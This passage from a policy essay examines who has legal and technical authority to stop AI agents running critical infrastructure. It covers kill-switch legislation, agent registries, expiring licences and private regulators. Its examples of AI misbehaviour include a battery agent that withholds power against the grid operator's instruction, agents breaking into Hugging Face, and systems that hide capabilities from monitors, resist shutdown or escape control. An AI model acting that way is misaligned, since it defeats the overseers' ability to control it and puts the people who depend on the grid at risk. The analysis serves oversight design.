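An attacker who knew exactly which readings made a control system shut down could try to fake them. A public register could show attackers which utilities depend on the same software. Companies may be more candid in reports that their competitors and customers can't read. SB 53 reflects these concerns. It directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they pass reports on, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

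Secrecy also makes systems less safe, because other operators can't fix a fault they haven't heard about. NERC published its report on the Blue Cut fire, so every owner of a solar plant could learn that its inverters might shut down after misreading the frequency. Computer security engineers generally assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and try to build systems that stay safe anyway. A company can also call information sensitive when it is only embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

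Some institutions disclose only part of the information or delay its release. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The US energy regulator, FERC, gives some people sensitive grid documents if they show a need and sign a confidentiality agreement. A utility could similarly tell the resident with the dialysis machine how it ranks neighborhoods without revealing its relay settings. Security is therefore a better argument for limiting what an explanation contains than for the AI Act's complete exception.

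### Learning from accidents

Aviation combines confidential reporting with publication. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew thought "cleared for approach" allowed them to descend, while the controllers expected them to stay higher until they had passed the mountains. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

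The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. NASA removes the names, publishes many of the reports and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards. The FAA generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA can't order anyone to act, but it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Most of them describe events that harmed nobody, which a system that covered only serious incidents would miss.

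After an accident, many countries send investigators who are independent of both the company and its regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It makes recommendations, and the transportation department has to respond within 90 days to those addressed to it.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch works in a similar way, and Perez describes a case in which its findings had too little effect. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track. The investigators found that the lack of response had increased the passengers' fear. Ten years later about 100 people escaped from a train at Clapham Common in much the same way.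 The investigators listed the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

AI has no equivalent investigator with legal powers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a brief independent investigation. Their findings and OpenAI's own technical report described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, a valuable correction to early accounts of a single system that strayed while pursuing its goal. But outside investigators have no general legal right to examine a company's models and logs after an incident.

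### A say in the limits

Complaints about a decision usually come after the system's goals have been set. Santoro imagines a city that lets an AI platform balance costs, environmental targets and performance. Over time, the platform shifts investment toward neighborhoods that already do well. Residents complain to their elected officials, but the priorities that led to this result were set when the system was designed and approved. Residents would have to take part earlier to influence those priorities.

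Utility regulation in the United States gives outsiders one way to take part in decisions. When a utility wants to raise its prices or build a power line, the state commission typically opens a public proceeding. Consumer groups can submit evidence and question the utility's experts, and the commission must give reasons for its decision. In California, the commission can order the utility to pay a group's costs if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. Groups regularly receive these payments, which is some evidence that outsiders change results, although many of these cases concern prices rather than technical limits.

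Stock market rules are a clearer example of outsiders changing a limit. US exchanges must submit most rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the CFTC also asked a committee of eight outside experts, including the economists Robert Engle and Joseph Stiglitz, for advice. At the time, a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index could stop trading for an hour. In 2011 the committee suggested considering shortening the first halt, allowing halts later in the day and using the broader S&P 500 index instead of the Dow. The rules that took effect in 2013 made all three changes.

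Industry can change limits this way too. After drafts of NERC's inverter standard failed in votes, NERC held a technical conference with manufacturers, plant owners and others in September 2024. The next draft exempted more of the older plants from the frequency requirements, and it passed. People who knew the equipment had pointed out what it could not do, but they also had a financial interest in looser rules.

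Residents of Flint, Michigan, helped change the state's limit on lead in drinking water. After the city switched to a new water source in April 2014, residents soon complained about the water's color and smell, but officials insisted it was safe. In 2015 state officials had two high readings left out of the city's lead tests, which kept the official result below the federal threshold of 15 parts per billion. Residents then collected samples for researchers at Virginia Tech, who found widespread lead, and the pediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha found rising lead levels in children's blood. The city returned to its old supply that October. In 2018 Michigan adopted a stricter threshold of 12 parts per billion, to take effect in 2025.

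The residents succeeded because they could collect their own measurements. But they still needed scientists to make officials listen, and the city didn't return to its old supply until eighteen months after the switch.

The public can also comment on some AI policy. In 2026 the European Commission held a five-week public consultation on how to decide which AI systems are high-risk, including those in infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Comments could influence which systems come under the AI Act, but not the profit target or trading limits that an energy company gives its agent.

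### Whose knowledge counts?

Perez argues that AI law has narrowed standing. AI laws mostly rely on what the developer or operator knows, whereas older safety rules gave legal weight to what people nearby could see. In 1898, for example, London's Metropolitan Railway required everyone from drivers to gatekeepers to carry detonators, small explosive charges that they could clip to the rails. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, whoever had put it there.

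Even large institutions are excluded from these decisions. An airline has its own engineers and flight data, so it can challenge the manufacturer's account of a fault. A bank or hospital usually can't challenge an AI developer's account in this way, and if it sees a danger, it has no say in whether the model keeps running elsewhere. California's unsuccessful PAUSE Act would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after repeated signs that its user was in crisis, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator would have worked for the company or on its behalf.

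The contrast with the past is only partial. Railway staff carried the detonators, and chemical plants have long relied on trained operators. AI laws also let the public submit complaints and, in some states, incident reports. The more serious weakness is that recipients can often set this information aside without explaining why. Perez's survey excludes laws for particular sectors, such as utilities, which can give outsiders stronger rights.

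There are good reasons not to let everyone set or trigger technical limits. The frequency that damages a turbine doesn't depend on public opinion. People also misuse emergency controls. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Between stations, many modern alarms alert the driver, who decides where to stop, because stopping in a tunnel could be more dangerous for passengers than continuing to the next platform.

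Open consultations can also be flooded with fake comments. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student submitted with automated software. AI makes such campaigns easier to run and their comments harder to recognize. Even when comments are genuine, consultations tend to favor companies and organized groups, which can spend months on a technical proceeding.

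These objections apply less to the value judgments behind a limit. Engineers can estimate how much load a utility must disconnect to save the grid, but their expertise doesn't determine whether a hospital's neighborhood should always be spared while another loses power, or how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one blackout. Residents can help decide such questions in advance without being able to switch off the battery themselves.

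## Which mechanisms would make authority explicit, and what are the objections?

Residents could help settle such questions in advance, but somebody would still have to write down the answers and enforce them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that delay will make this harder, because as AI takes over work in American infrastructure, fewer people will be in a position to intervene and mistakes will cost more to fix. Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and are still struggling with the resulting cyberattacks.

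### Roles on paper

A government can publish a list of who should do what, as the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did in November 2024 with a framework for AI in critical infrastructure. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators among the groups with roles. Developers, for example, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators were to monitor how the AI performed and share the results. But the recommendations were voluntary, as the law firm Alston & Bird pointed out, so they gave nobody the power to stop a system.

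DHS wrote the framework with a board of outside advisers that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, according to TechTarget. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself from 7 March, within four months of the framework's release, along with a council in which agencies and infrastructure companies had coordinated on security. The notice did not mention the framework.

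The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a "profile" that would apply its voluntary AI guidance to infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe the plan in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note from April. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and turn them into requirements for their suppliers. One of the note's examples is an optimization system that degrades gracefully when conditions worsen and alerts its human supervisors. The note does not propose to give anyone the power to stop or restart such a system.

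Laws and contracts can also give voluntary guidance force. Montana already requires operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to consider a recognized framework such as NIST's, and a utility could copy parts of the profile into its contracts. Such a contract might give the battery's owner a right to the developer's logs, but it would give the grid operator no rights unless the two companies wrote them in.

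The White House also chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits for advanced AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Perez notes that the accord contains nothing about halting a system.

Critics can fairly object that this is paperwork and gives no one control. NERC's grid standards are also documents, but FERC can enforce them, and grid operators can give binding orders under them.

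### A duty to be able to stop

Perez proposes a legal duty instead. In the incident study, there was usually no technical means of stopping agentic systems, so Perez would first require companies to maintain a working way to stop an agent at any of the six stopping points they control. These companies might include cloud providers, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. A public agency could then order them to interrupt a particular activity when serious harm is imminent.

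Each order would have to meet several conditions. For the battery, an order might look like this:

| Part of the order | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Activity | The agent's bids and its commands to one battery. The model's other users keep their access |
| Reason | The battery is 36 megawatts short while the grid is low on reserves |
| Expiry | Midnight, unless officials show again that the order is necessary |
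| Restart | After 149 simulated evenings without a failure, certified by the grid operator |
| Review | An independent panel hears the company's objections the next morning |

If an operator in the EU sent credible evidence that an AI system might need stopping, Perez would also require the regulator to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a fixed deadline.

The rest of the design assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. Some actions, such as large payments, would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel them. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. This requirement would also make needless stops less harmful, and so justify stopping on weaker evidence.

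No country has tried the whole design, although the withdrawal and staged return of Fable 5 followed some of it, though no law required this. One weakness, already visible in the electricity sector, is that an expiry date restrains officials only if somebody else can question the renewal. The Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant to stay open for 90 days, but has renewed the order more than once.

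Several companies may also have to act together. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. A participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The group largely prevented the worm's author from controlling the infected machines, but millions stayed infected.

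Perez proposes a shutdown plan that binds every company involved before the agent starts work. This could work within one country. But if the battery is in Ohio and the agent's program runs on a server in Singapore, an American agency would have to rely on the cloud company's American business or on Singapore's help, and both might be too slow.

### Forged commands

Every additional person who can stop an agent is another person an attacker could impersonate. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers using controls that staff needed for ordinary work, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A system that let one official halt hundreds of batteries would be an attractive target because an attacker could misuse it in the same way.

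Perez would therefore require a check on who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority to send it. Equipment separate from the agent should make this check and carry out the stop, so that the agent can neither decide whether to obey nor disable the switch.

These checks take time. Requiring two officials to approve every remote shutdown would protect the grid from a single stolen password but might delay a genuine stop past 18:05. A company could require more approvals for commands that affect many batteries and let an engineer on site halt one battery immediately. An attacker would then have to visit each site to do the same damage.

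### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9917, would write part of this idea into U.S. law. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and offer them to others. These companies would need the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

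The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
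- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn affected users and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check that the company had complied. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Suppose DHS issued an order at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027.

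| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Noon on Wednesday, 3 March | The company's last chance to ask DHS to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile |
| Monday, 8 March | DHS must decide on a request made at that deadline. If it does not answer, the request fails |
| Friday, 30 April | The last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no end date for the order. It also lacks conditions for a restart, as Perez points out, so a company could fix the fault in a week and still not know what it had to prove.

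The bill would help little in the battery case. The energy company that owns the battery does not offer AI to others, so DHS could give orders only to the developer, and only if the developer was large enough. The secretary could act only after an incident, which would be too late to prevent a blackout at 18:03. The agent's behavior might not even count as an incident, because the bill refers to the intentions and instructions of the AI system's own developer and operator. The agent disobeyed the grid operator, but the energy company wanted a profit.

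In other cases the power would be very broad, because three of the four kinds of incident require no minimum harm. An agent that pursued a harmless goal its developer had not intended could technically qualify, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the statute's broader definitions would bind a future secretary.

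### Abuse, disruption and backup generators

Governments have misused similar powers over communications. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many during protests, conflicts or exams. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic was much milder, but the government never published it. The kill switch bill would improve on this by requiring DHS to explain each order to Congress. But it would exempt companies' confidential submissions from public records requests, so outsiders might still be unable to judge whether an order was justified.

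Businesses worry instead about how they would keep operating after a shutdown, a question raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organizations to plan for one. The bill partly answers this objection by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules on shutdown capability. DHS could also suspend a single account instead of a whole model, provided it knew which accounts ran infrastructure.

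An order might also fail in practice. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether American officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If private companies refused to help, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find the building where the system was running, which might have its own generators. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

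Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is a good reason to require drills. An agency could practice stopping a test agent at a participating cloud company and publish how long it took.

### Tying an agent to an owner

A regulator that wants to stop an agent must first find out whose it is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems for this. An agent would carry an identifier linked to a person or company responsible for it, and perhaps certificates describing its behavior. Agents could also use separate communication channels from people, so that a service could shut them out during an incident without cutting off human users.

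*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to record what the owner has allowed. The method extends the login systems that many websites already use. It uses three linked digital credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent, and state what the user permits the agent to do. The energy company might sign a credential that lets its agent offer up to 60 megawatts in one market until midnight. The market's computers would check the signature, reject any bid that exceeded 60 megawatts or arrived after midnight, and record the company's name beside each bid.

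Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a login system can confirm that an agent was allowed to use an account, but can't establish who is legally responsible for what the agent did there. They propose a registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person, with machine-readable rules that software checks each time the agent acts. Withdrawing an agent's authority in the registry would serve as a legal kill switch.

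These schemes would give considerable power to whoever runs the registry, and to the exchanges and platforms that decide which agents to admit. Experience with company identifiers suggests the exchanges and platforms matter more. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to trace who had traded with which part of the bank, so they created the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company. Adoption in Europe rose sharply when EU rules that took effect in 2018 barred investment firms from trading for clients that needed a code but didn't have one.

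An identifier would not have made the battery deliver its 60 megawatts, because the agent had permission to offer up to that amount and chose to deliver 24. It would have helped the grid operator learn faster whom to call. If it included the model's name, the regulator could also have searched for other agents built on the same model. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their system as one of its limits, and say that how to test it in practice is an open question. Agents that copy themselves or belong to criminals are the least likely to register. An exchange can refuse unregistered agents, but a registry does little to protect a water utility that one of them attacks.

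### Permission that runs out

An agent normally keeps running until somebody stops it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, proposed the opposite default for AI processors. A security module on the chip would check for a license key that the owner had to renew periodically. Without a valid key, the chip would stop working or slow down, so stopping a system would only require refusing the next renewal.

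Perez sees this as a partial answer to the problem of companies that judge for themselves whether to stop. How well it works depends on who renews the permission and what evidence they see. Nothing would change if the energy company automatically renewed its own agent's permission, but the grid operator could demand a recent log each time if it were in charge of renewals.

A shorter permission lets the grid operator stop an agent sooner, but it has to be renewed more often. If each permission lasted five minutes, an agent could continue for at most five minutes after the operator decided to stop it, and for two and a half on average. But the battery would need 105,120 renewals a year. If one in 100,000 failed by accident, the battery would lose its agent about once a year. A breakdown at a shared renewal service would be worse, because it could stop hundreds of agents at once.

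This has happened with ordinary software. In December 2018 an expired digital certificate, the only fault in Ericsson's equipment, cut off mobile data for most of a day for up to 32 million users of the O2 network in Britain.

Expiring permission is therefore safest when the system has a working fallback. If the agent's permission ran out, the battery's ordinary controls could take over and hold its output steady. A hospital or water plant that used an agent would need a similar fallback, and the maker of the chips running the agent has no way of knowing whether its customers' customers have one.

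### Licensed private regulators

Public agencies may lack the staff and technical knowledge to judge an agent's logs. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. A government would set the required result, such as a maximum accident rate. Companies that build or use AI would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor compliance and punish violations. The government would audit the private regulators and could withdraw their licenses if they failed to achieve the required result.

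Hadfield and Clark hope competition would lead private regulators to invent better methods, such as software that continuously tests samples of a bank's transactions. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept. Hadfield and Clark see the lack of such government control as a weakness of leaving standards to industry. They do not expect private regulation to work everywhere. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be among the companies buying the regulators' services.

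The obvious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides unusually good evidence on this, from an experiment with private auditors who checked factories for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, the factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they checked polluted less.

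The results suggest that private inspection can work if the inspected company does not choose the inspector. Removing that choice would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. A government could let private regulators compete for licenses but assign their clients by lottery.

Rare disasters create a further problem, because a government can't easily tell a good regulator from a lucky one. Suppose the clients of a good regulator cause a blackout in 5 percent of years, and those of a bad regulator in 10 percent. The chance that neither group causes a blackout over five years is 0.95^5 × 0.9^5, or about 46 percent. The government would then have identical blackout records for both regulators, so it would have to judge them partly by drills, near misses and the quality of their tests.

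Connecticut will try a small version of this idea. From 2027 to 2030, according to Perez, the state may approve up to five independent organizations to verify that AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Taking part is voluntary, the verifiers can't force a company to give them access, and the state can't use their findings in its own enforcement. The pilot may reveal how well verifiers can test a model, but it will provide little evidence of whether they can make an unwilling company stop one.

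### Supervisors with their own AI

Private regulators could still be too slow during a crisis. The economists Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in a 2024 column for the policy site VoxEU that financial authorities need AI systems of their own. These would connect directly to the systems of banks and trading firms, so that a supervisor could ask, before prices fell, how a firm's AI would react.

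They also want some responses to start automatically. Under a "triggered facility", a central bank would commit in advance to lend or buy once a market reached a certain level of stress, without waiting for a meeting. In September 2022 the Bank of England began buying British government bonds to stop a spiral of forced sales by pension funds. It acted five days after the government budget that had set off the fall in prices, whereas AI agents might complete such a spiral in minutes.

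Such a promise could prevent a panic as well as end one. An agent that knows the central bank will buy after a 10 percent fall has no reason to bet on a fall of 20 percent. The Federal Reserve has used a simple version since 2021. It offers to lend cash overnight against US government bonds at a preset rate, which discourages panic over where the next loan will come from.

Firms might take more chances because they expect a rescue, or push prices toward the trigger to sell to the central bank. Daníelsson and Uthemann accept that a badly designed facility would have this effect, but think a good one would rarely need to spend anything. The power to choose the trigger would be valuable, and banks would lobby over it. The authorities' AI might also make the same mistakes as the firms' AI if both came from the same few suppliers. Nobody yet knows how well direct links between the authorities'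 and firms' systems would work in a real crisis.

The idea is less new for the power grid, where relays already disconnect customers at preset frequencies. A grid operator's AI could add a slower, gentler response, such as capping the output of all batteries built on one model after two of them fail in the same way.

### The battery's missing rules

The table shows how American law at the end of 2026 would divide responsibility for the battery in a market that FERC regulates. The energy company that operates the battery can always stop or restart its own agent, so the table covers who else could do so. "Empty" marks a question that current law does not specifically answer, and is followed by a possible answer based on the proposals above.

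| | The battery misses its 60 megawatts | Suspected market manipulation | Unexplained behavior within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the deviation? | NERC's standards and the grid operator's instruction | Congress and FERC | **Empty:** the energy company, in a plan it shares with the grid operator |
| Who detects it? | The grid operator, from its meter | The market's independent monitor | **Empty:** the energy company, from the agent's logs |
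| Who else may stop the agent? | **Empty:** the grid operator, until the shortage ends | **Empty:** FERC, by a short emergency order | **Empty:** nobody, unless serious harm is imminent |
| Who must be told? | The grid operator, if the battery can't comply | FERC, by the monitor | **Empty:** the developer |
| Who else must approve a restart? | **Empty:** the grid operator, after an agreed test | **Empty:** FERC, after seeing the agent's logs | **Empty:** nobody, if the company records its reasons |
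| Who pays? | The energy company pays any penalties. Blackout victims may get nothing | The energy company pays penalties and gives up its profit | The energy company bears the cost of stopping |

Half of the 18 cells are empty. In the first column, the grid operator can give orders about the battery's output or disconnect it, but has no authority over the agent. It could therefore get its 60 megawatts at 18:03 and face the same agent again at 18:10. An emergency order with a restart test would close that gap.

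FERC has strong powers to punish market manipulation, but it acts slowly. In 2013 it suspended a J.P. Morgan subsidiary's right to sell electricity at market prices for six months for misleading the authorities. The bank later agreed to pay $410 million over bidding in California and the Midwest that had begun in 2010. FERC's rule also covers only deliberate or reckless deception. If the battery's agent learns by itself that holding back power raises the price, investigators may struggle to find anyone who intended that result. Identifiers and logs would help them establish what the company knew, and when.

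A few of the cells would be different under European law once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Operators would then have to suspend and report an agent classed as high-risk if it was dangerous, but not if its behavior was merely strange.

The third column is the hardest to fill well. An agent that finds a better strategy will often look strange at first, so a law that let officials stop any agent they didn't understand would cause many needless halts. Smaller measures suit this case better. The energy company could cap the battery's output at 30 megawatts while its engineers investigated, if the grid operator agreed and had other power available. Before the agent's first evening, the company could also write down how much energy it expects the agent to hold back and under what conditions, and give the grid operator a dated copy, so that if the agent later did something odd, neither side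 could change the expectation to fit that evening's profit.
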